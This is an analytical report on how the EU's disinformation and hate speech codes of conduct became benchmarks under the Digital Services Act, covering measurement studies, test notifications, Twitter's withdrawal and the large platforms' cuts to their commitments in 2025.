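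The ranking is hard to interpret because it depends on how each platform's search works as well as on how much disinformation there is. Suppose two platforms carry the same false posts about vaccines. If one puts health authorities at the top of its search results and the other simply matches the user's words, the second will look much worse, even though both may recommend the false posts equally often to people who never search for them. Mündges and Park object that most people find content through personalised feeds, and conclude that the pilot was too limited for its purpose.

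A second TrustLab study, the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024), covered three times as many posts and added France, but no longer included X. Facebook now had the highest discoverability, and YouTube again had the lowest. TrustLab saw no label or other action by the platform on 95% of the misinformation it found. This is not a failure rate, because posts the platforms had deleted could not appear in the search results, and TrustLab could not see whether a platform had quietly reduced a post's reach.

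A consortium of fact-checkers and researchers has since come closer to measuring what people see. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. The consortium used keywords, half of them neutral terms such as "migrants", to collect about 3.3 million posts on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. It sampled 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, and fact-checkers judged each one.

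On TikTok, about 25% of the posts in this sample contained false or misleading claims, compared with 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. The sample covered only widely viewed posts on five contentious subjects. The ranking is quite different from TrustLab's, in which X looked worst in 2023. Here X had a lower share than TikTok and Facebook and about the same share as YouTube, all of which belong to the code's largest signatories. X did worse on engagement, with accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation receiving about ten times as much per post as credible accounts of similar size.

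TikTok's figure of 97% covers the first half of 2025. In the spring of that year, the consortium found false or misleading claims in about 20% of its TikTok sample in its first measurement. Both figures can be right, because TikTok counts videos that break its own rules, and a video can mislead people without breaking them.

One measurement was taken before the code's conversion in July 2025 and the other after it. The share rose on TikTok and YouTube and stayed broadly stable on Facebook, Instagram and X, so there is no sign of an early improvement. But the figures cannot show that the code failed, because nobody knows what the share would have been without it, and the news changed between spring and autumn.

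Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of public posts, and only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their research interfaces, and for the rest the consortium used search functions and outside tools. No platform cooperated on non-public data, such as records of which accounts earn money. The consortium has its own interests, since platforms promise fact-checkers work and funding under the code. Its money came from the European Media and Information Fund, to which Google had committed €25 million over five years, according to Botan and Meyer.

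### Test notifications under the hate speech code

Another EU code, against illegal hate speech, uses outside testers. Platforms first agreed it with the Commission in 2016, and a revised version gained the same status under the DSA in January 2025. Its signatories, which include X, promise to review within 24 hours at least half of the notifications they receive from selected non-profit and public bodies. To test this, these bodies spend up to six weeks reporting content they consider illegal and recording how each platform responds.

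The first exercise under the revised code ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. The main finding of the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) is that the platforms kept their promise to review most notifications within 24 hours. All 12 signatories had agreed to take part, but only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant notifications.

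The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH, 2026) coordinated the exercise and published figures for more than 2,000 cases. Some groups reported content both as ordinary users and through special channels for partner organisations.

| Platform | Assessed within 24 hours | Gave feedback to ordinary users | Removed after an ordinary report | Removed after a partner's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
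| Instagram | 82% | 87% | 39% | 17% |
| TikTok | 77% | 82% | 62% | 67% |
| Facebook | 72% | 95% | 60% | 36% |
| X | 55% | 59% | 53% | 53% |
| YouTube | 20% | 26% | 27% | No data |

YouTube's 20% does not fit the Commission's finding. This may be partly because INACH relied on the platforms' responses, so a notification that YouTube reviewed without replying would count as unassessed. INACH's figures also leave out two of the participating groups. Another possible reason is that the two sides disagreed about which notifications should count. According to the Commission, every platform except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, and many of the errors seem to have come from testers using the wrong reporting channel.

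A test of this kind therefore still depends on agreement about what counts as a valid notification. *Something Old, Something New*, an article on the revised code, points out that the code also allows testers to be suspended if they make a significant number of errors. This protects platforms from careless reports but gives testers a reason to avoid difficult cases. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes how civil society groups began by collecting data for the Commission, then went on to criticise the exercise and gather their own evidence.

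Speed is only part of what matters to someone who reports a post. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* describes separate monitoring during 2025, in which TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess notices but left nearly 80% of the reported content online. Facebook took a median of 41 days to handle illegal content reported by ordinary users. These results are much worse than those of the official exercise, although the content and methods may have differed. In Malta, INACH's testers could not get any text or video in Maltese removed, even when they supplied translations.

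Trends are harder to establish because the method has changed so much that the Commission warns against comparing the 2025 results with earlier rounds. Electron Libre reported that platforms removed 60.6% of the content in the 2025 exercise, down from roughly 64% in 2022. INACH considers the latest results much better than those of the previous year.

Despite these disputes, the hate speech exercise produces evidence that the disinformation code's reports do not. An outsider flags content, the platform responds or does not, and both sides can examine the case. The method would only partly transfer to disinformation, because most of it is lawful and platforms have no duty to remove it on request. But it could test some of the disinformation code's promises. Researchers could submit political advertisements to a platform that says it bans them, or report a known set of fake accounts and count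 how many remain a week later.

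## How a voluntary code became a legal benchmark

The DSA encourages codes of conduct but doesn't require anyone to sign one. Article 45 sets out how a code gains official status. Article 35(1)(h) and recital 104 cover what a very large platform may gain by taking part and risk by refusing. Article 75 covers what can happen after the Commission has found a breach of the Act. None of these provisions makes a commitment in a code legally binding.

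### The rules on codes in the DSA

Under Article 45 of the DSA, the Commission and the Board "shall encourage and facilitate" voluntary codes at EU level that help to apply the Act. If a significant systemic risk (in the DSA's sense) affects several very large platforms, the Commission may invite them to draw up a code with specific measures and regular reports. It can also invite smaller services, national authorities and campaign groups. Griffin points out that the DSA leaves the writing to private parties. Separately, under Article 35(3), the Commission can issue its own guidelines on reducing a particular risk after a public consultation.

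The Commission and the Board then assess the code. The European Commission's *Commission Opinion of 20.1.2025 on the assessment of the Code of conduct* (2025), which concerns the hate speech code, lists four conditions:

- The code helps to apply the DSA properly and respects other EU law, particularly on competition and personal data.
- It clearly states its specific objectives.
- It contains key performance indicators, which are figures for measuring whether it achieves those objectives.
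- It takes account of the needs and interests of everyone concerned, especially citizens.

These conditions concern the text of the code, so a code can pass because it contains suitable indicators, even if its signatories have so far supplied poor figures. The Commission and the Board must keep monitoring the code and publish their conclusions. If signatories systematically fail to comply, Article 45(4) allows the two bodies to "invite" them "to take the necessary action". The article does not define "systematic" or provide for fines, orders or expulsion.

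Article 35(1) lists 11 kinds of measure that "may" be suitable for reducing risks. Point (h) is starting or adjusting cooperation with other platforms through a code of conduct. A platform can leave out this measure, or any other, if it does not suit its service.

Under Recital 104, the Commission may consider a very large platform's "adherence to and compliance with" a code an appropriate way of reducing risk. If a company refuses the Commission's invitation to take part "without proper explanations", the Commission could take that into account, where relevant, when deciding whether the company has broken the Act. Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law but cannot create duties. An unexplained refusal is therefore at most one piece of evidence that a company has not done what Article 35 requires, and is not an offence in itself.

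Article 75 applies once the Commission has formally found that a very large platform broke a duty that applies only to such services. Under the Council of the European Union's text of the Act, the company must then draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit of the remedy. The plan may also include, where appropriate, a commitment to take part in a relevant code. Under Recital 145, the Commission should consider whether the plan includes this commitment when judging if it is sufficient. If the plan is unsuitable, or the breach continues after the company has carried it out, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments and start the procedure for blocking access to the service.

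A company that had declined to join a code could therefore have a strong reason to offer to join. But signing the disinformation code would not remedy much by itself, because each signatory chooses its own commitments. A useful action plan would have to name the commitments the company would accept.

### The conversion of the disinformation code

The Commission had planned to turn the voluntary code into a legal benchmark since its 2021 guidance. In that guidance, which EU Monitor reproduces, it told very large platforms that they in particular would benefit from joining the code in anticipation of their duties under the proposed Digital Services Act.

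By the summer of 2024 the DSA was fully in force, but the signatories had not applied for conversion. In a report that July, the Board said it and the Commission urged them "to proceed swiftly", according to Euronews (2024). The signatories amended the text in October and, Hermanns records, asked both bodies to assess it. The media regulators' group, ERGA, which had a seat on the code's Task-force, declared its full support that December and expected its successor body to stay involved (ERGA 2024).

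The signatories completed their paperwork in January 2025. The amended preamble published by the European Commission allowed each of them to revise its subscription document at this point and made the revised documents the basis for the assessment. Several large platforms used these revisions to reduce their commitments considerably, as Agence Europe reported in *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*.

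On 13 February 2025 the Commission issued its opinion, numbered C(2025) 1008, and the Board published separate conclusions. Both found that the code met the conditions in Article 45. According to the European Commission's announcement, they also recommended that the platforms:

- promptly finish the Rapid Response System, extend it to all national elections and crises, and use it effectively;
- discuss their commitments in the code's main areas with the Task-force, and follow up with concrete action;
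- supply the data missing from their reports, and enough data to develop and measure structural indicators, including new ones.

The Rapid Response System allows fact-checkers and campaign groups to alert platforms to urgent content they consider a threat to an election. The Commission considered it very effective during the 2024 European elections. The announcement included no deadline for the recommendations and no consequence for ignoring them.

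The recommendation on data shows that the test in Article 45 is undemanding. Platforms had been omitting national figures from their reports since 2023, and the structural indicators were unfinished, but the Commission and the Board still decided that the code met the condition on performance indicators.

In 2022 the Commission had declined to endorse the same commitments, partly because signatories could choose which ones to adopt. Signatories could still choose in 2025, but by then the DSA had given the Commission a procedure for assessing a code's text while leaving it free to judge each company's conduct later. The Commission could therefore endorse the code without approving the commitments that Google or TikTok had selected.

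The conversion took effect on 1 July 2025, a date chosen to fit the annual cycle of DSA audits. From then on, independent auditors had to examine whether very large platforms had kept their commitments. The DSA also requires each of these platforms to have compliance officers, whose tasks include monitoring commitments under recognised codes. The most direct legal effects of the conversion are therefore duties to check existing commitments, and it did not oblige any company to make new ones.

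### The hate speech code

The hate speech code had completed the same procedure about three weeks earlier. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had agreed the original version in May 2016, and eight more signatories joined later. The signatories proposed a revised text on 29 April 2024 and told the Commission in June that they wanted it assessed under the DSA. When the Commission gave its opinion on 20 January 2025, the code covered seven very large platforms: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube.

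The hate speech code is much shorter than the disinformation code, with five commitments instead of 43. Signatories promise to have clear rules against hate speech, review test notifications quickly, take part in the monitoring, cooperate with campaign groups, and support education and campaigns that counter hate speech.

The hate speech code also covers speech that is already a crime. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Platforms that sign the code promise to act against such speech faster and more consistently. The disinformation code has no comparable legal definition to rely on.

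Griffin notes that the DSA's rules on reporting and removing illegal content have largely overtaken the 2016 promises. The Commission's opinion acknowledges that some of those promises inspired the rules. The revised code mainly adds the 24-hour target for test notifications and a method of checking it.

The hate speech code is easier for a regulator to use because it sets a numerical target. If a platform reviews 30% of valid notifications in time, it has missed that target. The disinformation code often asks for policies that are "appropriate and tailored", so a regulator has to decide what those words require before it can say whether a platform has fallen short.

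The Commission has described the legal effect of the hate speech code with varying confidence. Its press release *Commission welcomes the integration of the revised Code of conduct* (2025) says that very large platforms can adhere to the code "to demonstrate their compliance" with the duty to reduce the spread of illegal content. The Commission's general page about the code is more cautious, and says only that adherence "may be considered" an appropriate measure. In its opinion on the code, the Commission adds that it will judge case by case whether the commitments are appropriate for the risks, and that it remains free to take any enforcement action. The opinion is a better guide than the press release because it is the formal assessment and closely follows recital 104 of the Digital Services Act.

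### What "benchmark" means

The word "benchmark" comes from the Commission's announcement of February 2025, which called the disinformation code "a significant and meaningful benchmark for determining DSA compliance". It does not appear in Article 35, Article 45 or recital 104 of the DSA. A benchmark in this sense is a standard against which a regulator may compare a company's conduct. It has less legal force than a binding rule and protects a company less than a presumption of conformity would.

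| Type of standard | If a company follows it | If a company departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | It has obeyed that rule | It has broken the law and may face a penalty |
| Standard with a presumption of conformity | The regulator treats it as compliant unless someone shows otherwise | It must show that it complies in another way |
| Benchmark | The regulator may count this in its favour | The regulator may count this against it, but must still establish a breach of the law |

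EU product law often uses a presumption of conformity. If a toy manufacturer follows the official European standard for small parts, its toys are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, and an inspector who disagrees has to show why. A platform that follows the disinformation code has no such protection, so the Commission can assess its measures without regard to the code.

The Commission also cannot punish a company merely for departing from the code. Article 73 does not include broken promises under a code among the grounds for a decision against a very large platform. The grounds are a breach of the Act itself, of interim measures, or of commitments that the Commission has made binding under Article 71.

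The DSA uses "commitment" both for a promise made under a code and for one that a company under investigation offers to the Commission under Article 71. The Commission may make an Article 71 commitment binding and end the case. Suppose a platform promises to publish the sponsor of every political advertisement. If the promise is in its subscription document under the code, breaking it does not directly lead to a penalty. But breaking it can lead to a fine if the platform offered it to settle an investigation and the Commission made it binding.

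It is also unclear how much of the code a company must accept before the benchmark counts in its favour. The Commission's 2025 announcement refers to "full adherence to the Code". The preamble, which the signatories wrote, mentions signing up to all commitments and measures that are "relevant and pertinent" to their services. The Commission's notice on the reports of March 2026 describes the code as a benchmark for providers that "adhere to and comply with its Commitments".

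These wordings could lead to different results. A social network that accepts half of the code and keeps every promise in that half has probably not shown "full adherence". Under the preamble, the result would depend on whether the omitted half was relevant to its service. The network could argue that it satisfies the 2026 wording. Recital 104, which is part of the law, mentions compliance with "a given code of conduct" but does not address codes that let signatories choose their commitments.

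### How the benchmark applies to three platforms

Suppose three very large platforms all find in their risk assessments that false stories about voting procedures spread widely on their services before elections.

The first platform has accepted every commitment relevant to its service and keeps them all. The Commission may conclude that this is an appropriate way of reducing the risk, but it may also find that the platform is still breaking the law, because Article 35 requires measures "tailored to the specific systemic risks" of each service. The code was written for search engines, social networks and advertising firms, and may not deal with the main cause of the problem on this platform. Compliance with the code is not a defence if the platform's recommender system keeps promoting the false stories and the company does nothing about it.

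Complying with the code also does not fulfil the platform's other legal duties, such as maintaining a public library of advertisements or giving researchers access to data. Under the preamble, the law takes priority where these duties overlap with the code. Even so, the Commission would probably find it harder to criticise a platform that complied with the code than one that ignored it, because the Commission has publicly called the commitments "a strong set of mitigation measures".

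A platform might instead accept the same commitments but break its promise to act against fake accounts. The Commission may treat this as evidence against the platform, but must still show that its remaining measures are not reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Commission would have a good case if fake accounts were spreading the stories and the platform had no other measures in place, but a poor one if the broken promise were to report how many people had visited a media literacy page, which has little to do with the risk. The platform could also answer that it had replaced the promised measure with a better one.

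The Digital Services Act has no specific penalty for publishing a wrong figure in a report under the disinformation code. But if the Commission formally asks a company for that figure and the company negligently or deliberately gives an incorrect answer, Article 74 allows the Commission to fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover.

The third platform has not signed the code and relies on its own measures, but it may be complying fully with the Act. The Commission can use the code to ask why the platform does not cooperate with fact-checkers when its competitors do, and what it does instead. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025) argues that non-signatories must prove that they meet equivalent standards. The Commission will probably want to see this, but the Act requires the platform's measures to work for the risks of its own service, not to match the code item by item.

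If this platform had refused the Commission's invitation to take part without a proper explanation, recital 104 would allow the Commission to consider that too. The refusal could strengthen a case based on weak measures, but the Commission would still have to identify a provision of the Act that the platform had broken.

### Whether the code is still voluntary

*The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Jahangir, 2025) called the conversion a "strategic pivot", while the Commission continued to describe the code as voluntary. Griffin had already called the DSA's emphasis on codes being voluntary "paradoxical and arguably disingenuous", at least for very large platforms.

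A broader criticism is that the code lets public authorities restrict lawful speech indirectly. This criticism depends on four claims: that very large platforms cannot realistically refuse to take part, that the Commission largely determines the code's contents, that the code covers lawful speech, and that companies will restrict too much speech to avoid trouble. If all four are true, Europeans may lose access to lawful posts because of rules that no parliament has adopted.

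Griffin argues that joining a code is perhaps the simplest way for a company to show that it is reducing its risks, and that staying out may attract an investigation. When Twitter left the disinformation code in 2023, Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová acknowledged that the code was voluntary but warned that Twitter's compliance with EU law would be "scrutinised vigorously and urgently". Griffin takes this to confirm that the Commission is open to treating non-compliance with a code as a breach of Article 35. Jourová's warning can also be read more narrowly, to mean that a company that leaves will have to show by other means that it obeys the law.

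The code's membership suggests that companies can refuse to join. Snapchat is a very large platform and has signed the hate speech code, but neither it nor X was among the 42 signatories of the disinformation code in February 2025. Several of the platforms that stayed reduced their commitments just before the conversion, when they had most reason to please the Commission. Griffin was writing in 2024, before these reductions. Companies face real pressure to join, but "effectively mandatory" overstates it.

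There is better evidence that the Commission influences the code's content. It wrote detailed guidance for the 2022 code and chairs the Task-force. According to Griffin, participants generally understood that the Commission would not accept a text that fell short of its expectations. It also assesses the finished code and enforces the DSA, and Interface considers this combination of roles a problem. But the Commission might have more power without a code, because it could interpret the vague duty in Article 35 through its own guidelines and decisions. Griffin worries about the legitimacy of codes but still expects them to give other groups a say and make it harder for platforms to choose only convenient measures.

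The claim about lawful speech is correct for the disinformation code, although many of the code's commitments concern advertising money, fake accounts or access to data and do not require platforms to act against anyone's posts. The claim applies much less to the hate speech code, which deals with illegal content. Griffin cites Joan Barata and Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, who object to public authorities using the DSA's rules on systemic risk to press for the removal of lawful content. The Commission's first major guidance on risk reduction, which dealt with Russian disinformation, prompted their concern, and Griffin also reads the guidance as a call for more removals. But that pressure came from the duties in Articles 34 and 35 and would exist even if no platform had ever signed a code.

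The claim that companies restrict too much is the hardest to test. Article 35 requires platforms to pay particular attention to the effect of their measures on fundamental rights, so a company that carelessly removes lawful posts may be breaking the law. This safeguard is probably weaker in practice than on paper, because companies have more to fear from missing a false story than from restricting a lawful post. Journalists and officials notice when a false story spreads before an election, but hardly anyone notices when a platform shows a lawful post to fewer people.

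Griffin's analysis explains these incentives but does not measure what platforms did. To find out whether the code led to more restrictions, researchers would need to compare how signatories and non-signatories treated similar lawful posts before and after conversion. They would also need to separate the code's effect from that of Article 35, which applies to very large platforms whether or not they signed the code. The criticism identifies a serious risk in the DSA as a whole, but so far has not shown that the code makes it worse.

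### Whether the code has any force

Other critics think the code requires too little of platforms. Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group and signatory since 2023, titled its analysis of the January 2025 reductions *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. On this view, companies choose their commitments, can drop them later and face no direct penalty for breaking them. The Commission endorsed the code even after companies had reduced their commitments. A benchmark produced this way may require only what the companies were already willing to do.

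Signatories have considerable freedom to drop commitments. The preamble lets them unsubscribe from any that cease to be "relevant, pertinent and practicable". Relevance depends mostly on what the service does, but a company could call a measure impracticable because it is expensive. The company must explain its decision, but the Task-force cannot veto it.

The code's defenders can reply that a platform that drops a commitment keeps its duty under Article 35. If it stops working with fact-checkers, it must find another way to address any risk that their work was reducing. The Commission could also cite the platform's earlier subscription as public evidence that the company once considered the measure relevant. This is a good legal argument, but it protects users only if the Commission is prepared to use it against a company.

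The DSA's text can fairly be criticised for lacking a direct penalty for breaking a code. Even for "systematic failure", Article 45(4) provides only for inviting signatories to do better. The annual audits partly address this, since before July 2025 no signatory had to let an outsider check whether it kept its promises. However, the preamble says that each company is expected to give its auditors the criteria it uses to judge its own compliance, and that these will differ between companies. Interface warns that such codes may remain "performative" without stronger monitoring, and recommends independent monitoring with indicators that measure a code's impact as well as whether companies followed the procedure.

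The endorsement itself is harder to defend. Because the preamble made the revised subscription documents part of the assessment, the Commission and the Board could have considered the reductions before they decided. They asked for discussion and "concrete follow-up" but did not make the conversion conditional on either. They had a practical reason to go ahead, since refusing would have left the remaining commitments without a compulsory audit. But the platforms learned that they could withdraw promises shortly before an official assessment and still have the code recognised.

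Both criticisms could be right. The Commission may strongly influence a platform's work on elections, which officials and journalists watch closely, but have very little influence over whether the same platform pays for fact-checking in a small member state. The code would then put pressure on companies where speech is most politically sensitive, while leaving them free to avoid some of its more expensive promises.

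## Leaving a code, in whole or in part

A company can weaken or end its promises under the disinformation code in four ways:

- It can withdraw fully, which means that it stops being a signatory.
- It can withdraw partially, by remaining a signatory but dropping some commitments or measures from its subscription document.
- It can make a commitment conditional, by accepting it only if something else happens or by reserving the right to drop it later.
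- It can stay without complying, by leaving the promise in its subscription document and not carrying it out.

Anyone can see when a company withdraws or sets a condition, but non-compliance is discovered only if someone checks. Since July 2025, auditors have had to check whether very large platforms keep the commitments they accepted, so a platform that breaks one now risks a negative finding. Auditors have nothing to examine if the platform has already dropped the commitment, which gives a company that doubts it can keep one a reason to withdraw it.

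### The exit clauses

Under the *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* of 2018, a signatory could withdraw from the whole code "or from specific commitments within the Code at any time" by notifying the Commission and the other signatories. The shorter rule in *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022) is that a signatory "may withdraw from the Code by notifying the Task-force". Neither version requires a reason or a period of notice, or sets a penalty. The converted code keeps the 2022 clause.

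The rules on partial withdrawal changed twice. The 2022 preamble no longer mentioned leaving single commitments, only adding new ones as they became relevant. The signatories restored the option of dropping commitments in October 2024, when they amended the preamble for the conversion. According to the text published by the European Commission, a company that wants to drop a commitment must give its reasons in the subscription document and discuss a draft with the Task-force. Leaving the code is therefore formally easier than dropping one measure from it, since a company that leaves doesn't have to explain itself.

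### Twitter's exit in 2023

Twitter failed to comply with the 2022 code for a few months before leaving it. It had signed the code before Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022. When the first reports came out in February 2023, Twitter was the only major platform that had not submitted a complete one. The Commission complained that Twitter's report was short of data and contained no commitment to empower fact-checkers, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says*.

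Twitter left the disinformation code without announcing it. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, reported the departure in a tweet late on Friday 26 May 2023, after a day of rumours. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote, adding that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation under the DSA on 25 August and that his teams would be ready to enforce it. According to DW's *EU* (2023), Twitter had still not confirmed the withdrawal the next day. Hendrix reported in *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023) that an email asking for confirmation received only a poop emoji in reply.

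Breton was right that Twitter would still have legal obligations, but they were much less specific than the promises it had abandoned. The DSA does not require a very large platform to work with fact-checkers, sit on the Task-force or publish the code's figures for each country every six months. Twitter escaped these commitments by leaving the code, three months before the DSA's duties began to apply to it, and nobody could penalise it for leaving. The Commission's later case against X under the DSA concerns duties that apply whether or not a platform has signed the code.

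Twitter gave no reasons for leaving the code, so its motives are uncertain. Musk wanted fewer restrictions on speech and had already rolled back the company's rules on misinformation. He had also cut thousands of jobs, including many in content moderation and the entire Brussels office, so the company may not have had the staff to do what it had promised. Its incomplete report is consistent with either explanation.

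X remained in the EU's hate speech code when the Commission recognised the revised version in January 2025, and it took part in the test of notifications at the end of that year.

The hate speech code covers illegal speech, most of which X would have to act on anyway. The disinformation code is much longer and also asks platforms to act on lawful posts. X left the disinformation code but stayed in the hate speech code, which suggests that it objected to the disinformation code's requirements and not to EU codes in general.

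### What the large platforms dropped in January 2025

On 22 January 2025 the Commission published subscription documents that Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had revised before the code's conversion. Democracy Reporting International compared them with the 2022 documents for 11 services. It counted the code's 128 measures and four commitments that have no separate measures, 132 items in total. Services accepted an average of 76.8 of these in 2022 and 52.8 in 2025, a fall of 31%.

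| Part of the code | Average accepted in 2022 | Average accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political and issue advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Advertising placements | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools and information for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Integrity of services | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
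| Transparency Centre, Task-force and monitoring | 32.3 | 28.0 | −13% |
| Whole code | 76.8 | 52.8 | −31% |

The overall fall of 31% understates the change in what platforms promise to do about disinformation. The chapters on the Transparency Centre, the Task-force and monitoring are about running the code, which involves maintaining a website, attending meetings and filing reports. Without those chapters, the average service's promises fell from 44.5 measures in 2022 to 24.8 in 2025, or by 44%. The three chapters made up 42% of an average service's promises in 2022 and 53% in 2025.

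The companies also behaved very differently.

| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn (Microsoft) | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube (Google) | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram (Meta) | 113 | 96 | −15% |
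| Facebook (Meta) | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp (Meta) | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger (Meta) | 34 | 31 | −9% |

Microsoft's three services dropped 122 measures, nearly half of the 264 that all 11 services dropped. Without Microsoft, the overall fall would be 23%.

The average understates the withdrawal from fact-checking. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* found that LinkedIn and YouTube each dropped all 11 of the fact-checking measures they had accepted, and Google Search dropped all nine. Bing also withdrew from the whole chapter. Facebook and Instagram kept nine of their 11 measures and TikTok kept eight, but Meta attached a reservation to the chapter and TikTok attached a condition. After January 2025, none of these companies had an unqualified promise to work with fact-checkers.

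Counting measures is crude because it gives each one the same weight. TikTok dropped Measure 31.1, on using fact-checkers' work on its service, and Measure 31.3, on building a shared repository of fact-checks. The two count equally, although the first affects what users see much more directly. Every service also counts equally, so Bing affects the average as much as Facebook does.

The count also does not show what the companies did about disinformation before or after the cuts, though it is good evidence of what they were willing to be held to. A company may drop a promise that it never kept, in which case users lose nothing immediately, or it may drop a promise but continue the work.

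### The reasons the companies gave

Google said that the fact-checking commitments were not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for Search and YouTube to reduce the risk of disinformation. It described its existing measures as reasonable, proportionate and effective, and mentioned other tools for judging whether information is accurate, without naming them in the subscription document. The claim that the commitments were impracticable is hard to accept, because Google had kept them better than most of its competitors. EDMO's reviewers had rated it highly for both its cooperation with fact-checkers and its use of fact-checks in the first half of 2024.

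LinkedIn argued that the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks and "not a necessary mitigation in addition to those currently in effect". Democracy Reporting International compared this argument with the risk assessment LinkedIn published under the DSA in August 2024. In that assessment, LinkedIn rated election misinformation as "likely", its severity as "critical" and the overall risk as "high", and listed work with external fact-checkers among its remedies.

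LinkedIn could reply that a high risk does not make every remedy in the code necessary. Science Feedback's later measurement also suggests that LinkedIn has a much smaller problem than its competitors. But if LinkedIn was already using fact-checkers' work to reduce a risk it considered high, it should have explained why it could no longer promise to do so.

LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" for several other commitments. It considered terms such as "media literacy", "critical thinking" and "safe design practices" too vague. Democracy Reporting International answered that the code's reporting elements and indicators make it easier to audit than the DSA's general duties. One media literacy indicator, for example, measures how often people saw a campaign.

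LinkedIn is partly right. An auditor can confirm the number of views but cannot tell from it whether a company has done enough to "continue and strengthen" its efforts, as Commitment 17 requires. However, companies supply the criteria for their own audits, so LinkedIn could have defined the vague terms itself and accepted an audit on that basis.

LinkedIn also rejected Commitment 20, on tools that show users where a picture or video came from and how it has changed. It said that the commitment would force it to develop such technology, when it would rather adopt a solution made by others, such as C2PA, a standard for attaching this information to a file. Democracy Reporting International points out that the code itself names C2PA as a suitable example. TikTok (2022) had already declined both of the commitment's measures at the outset, calling it "imprudent" to sign up while the technology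 was unproven.

Microsoft's other services dropped different commitments. Bing withdrew from nearly all the measures on fake accounts, deepfakes and other manipulation, and its withdrawal accounts for the whole fall in that chapter. Microsoft Advertising dropped the measure that gives outside auditors access to check its figures on advertising money, along with commitments to report regularly and to provide enough staff and money to carry out the code. It is still a signatory, but it has very few commitments left that outsiders can hold it to.

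Meta made the smallest cuts. It said that the fact-checking chapter described its current practice in the EU, but that it would keep the chapter under review, in line with its announcement of 7 January 2025 about ending fact-checking in the United States. It named the introduction of Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to posts, as one possible reason for a change. The reservation added little to Meta's legal position, since the preamble already allowed it to drop measures later, but fact-checkers now had notice that their contracts in Europe might not last.

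TikTok accepted its remaining fact-checking measures "on the condition that other signatories providing similar services do likewise". Such a condition is sensible in principle, because a platform that pays for fact-checking when its rivals do not is at a disadvantage. If several companies each promise to act as long as the others do, all of them may keep paying. But this works only if at least one important rival is firmly committed. Meta had reserved the right to leave, and YouTube, which also competes with TikTok in short videos, had dropped the whole fact-checking chapter. On a strict reading, TikTok's condition was already unmet when the Commission published it.

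EFCSN (2025), the European network of fact-checking organisations, feared that Meta's "precarious agreement" would lower the standard for other platforms, and saw the same danger in TikTok's note. The network's members have a financial interest in the outcome, but it read the two documents correctly. If Meta used its reservation, TikTok would be free to withdraw too.

### How much the bans on political advertising explain

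Google and TikTok said that the measures on political advertising no longer applied to them because they did not allow such advertising. This was not the main reason for the cuts, since political advertising accounts for only 5.2 of the 24 measures that the average service dropped, a little over a fifth. Without that chapter and the three chapters on running the code, the average still falls from 35.0 measures to 20.5, or by 41% instead of 44%.

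Even that fifth is doubtful in TikTok's case. TikTok already banned political advertising when it signed in 2022, but it still accepted 24 measures in the chapter, explaining in its subscription document that it would apply them only to issue-based advertisements. The ban therefore cannot by itself explain why TikTok dropped all 24 in 2025. Mündges and Park had counted TikTok among the companies that opted out of most of this chapter, which suggests that it reported little under these measures even while they were in force.

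TikTok could answer that its ban now covers both political and issue advertising, because the amended code takes its definition of them from the EU's new regulation on political advertising. But Democracy Reporting International found that political actors got around TikTok's rules during the Romanian elections, and it argues that a policy of accepting no political advertisements "is also a policy" on which companies should report. Commitments 4 and 5, on a common definition and its consistent application, are arguably more useful to a platform with a ban, because it has to decide which advertisements to reject. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing its enforcement figures, but without a commitment to do so.

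Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop accepting political advertisements in the EU, saying that the new regulation's definitions were too broad to apply reliably at scale. Its ban is therefore a more direct result of a change in the law. But the regulation took effect only in October 2025, nine months after Google Advertising had dropped all its measures on political advertising.

### Whether promises shrink when they gain legal weight

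EFCSN saw a contradiction in companies accepting measures while they were voluntary and then retreating "as the Code gains legal strength". The implied explanation is that companies kept only the promises they were willing to have checked. In 2022 a platform could make a generous promise and break it with few consequences, as Twitter did, but from July 2025 an auditor would check each promise and the Commission could use the result in a case under the DSA.

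The timing and LinkedIn's complaint about audits both fit this explanation. But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the preamble invited every signatory to submit its revisions together with the request for conversion. A company that wanted to drop a measure for a different reason would probably have waited until then too.

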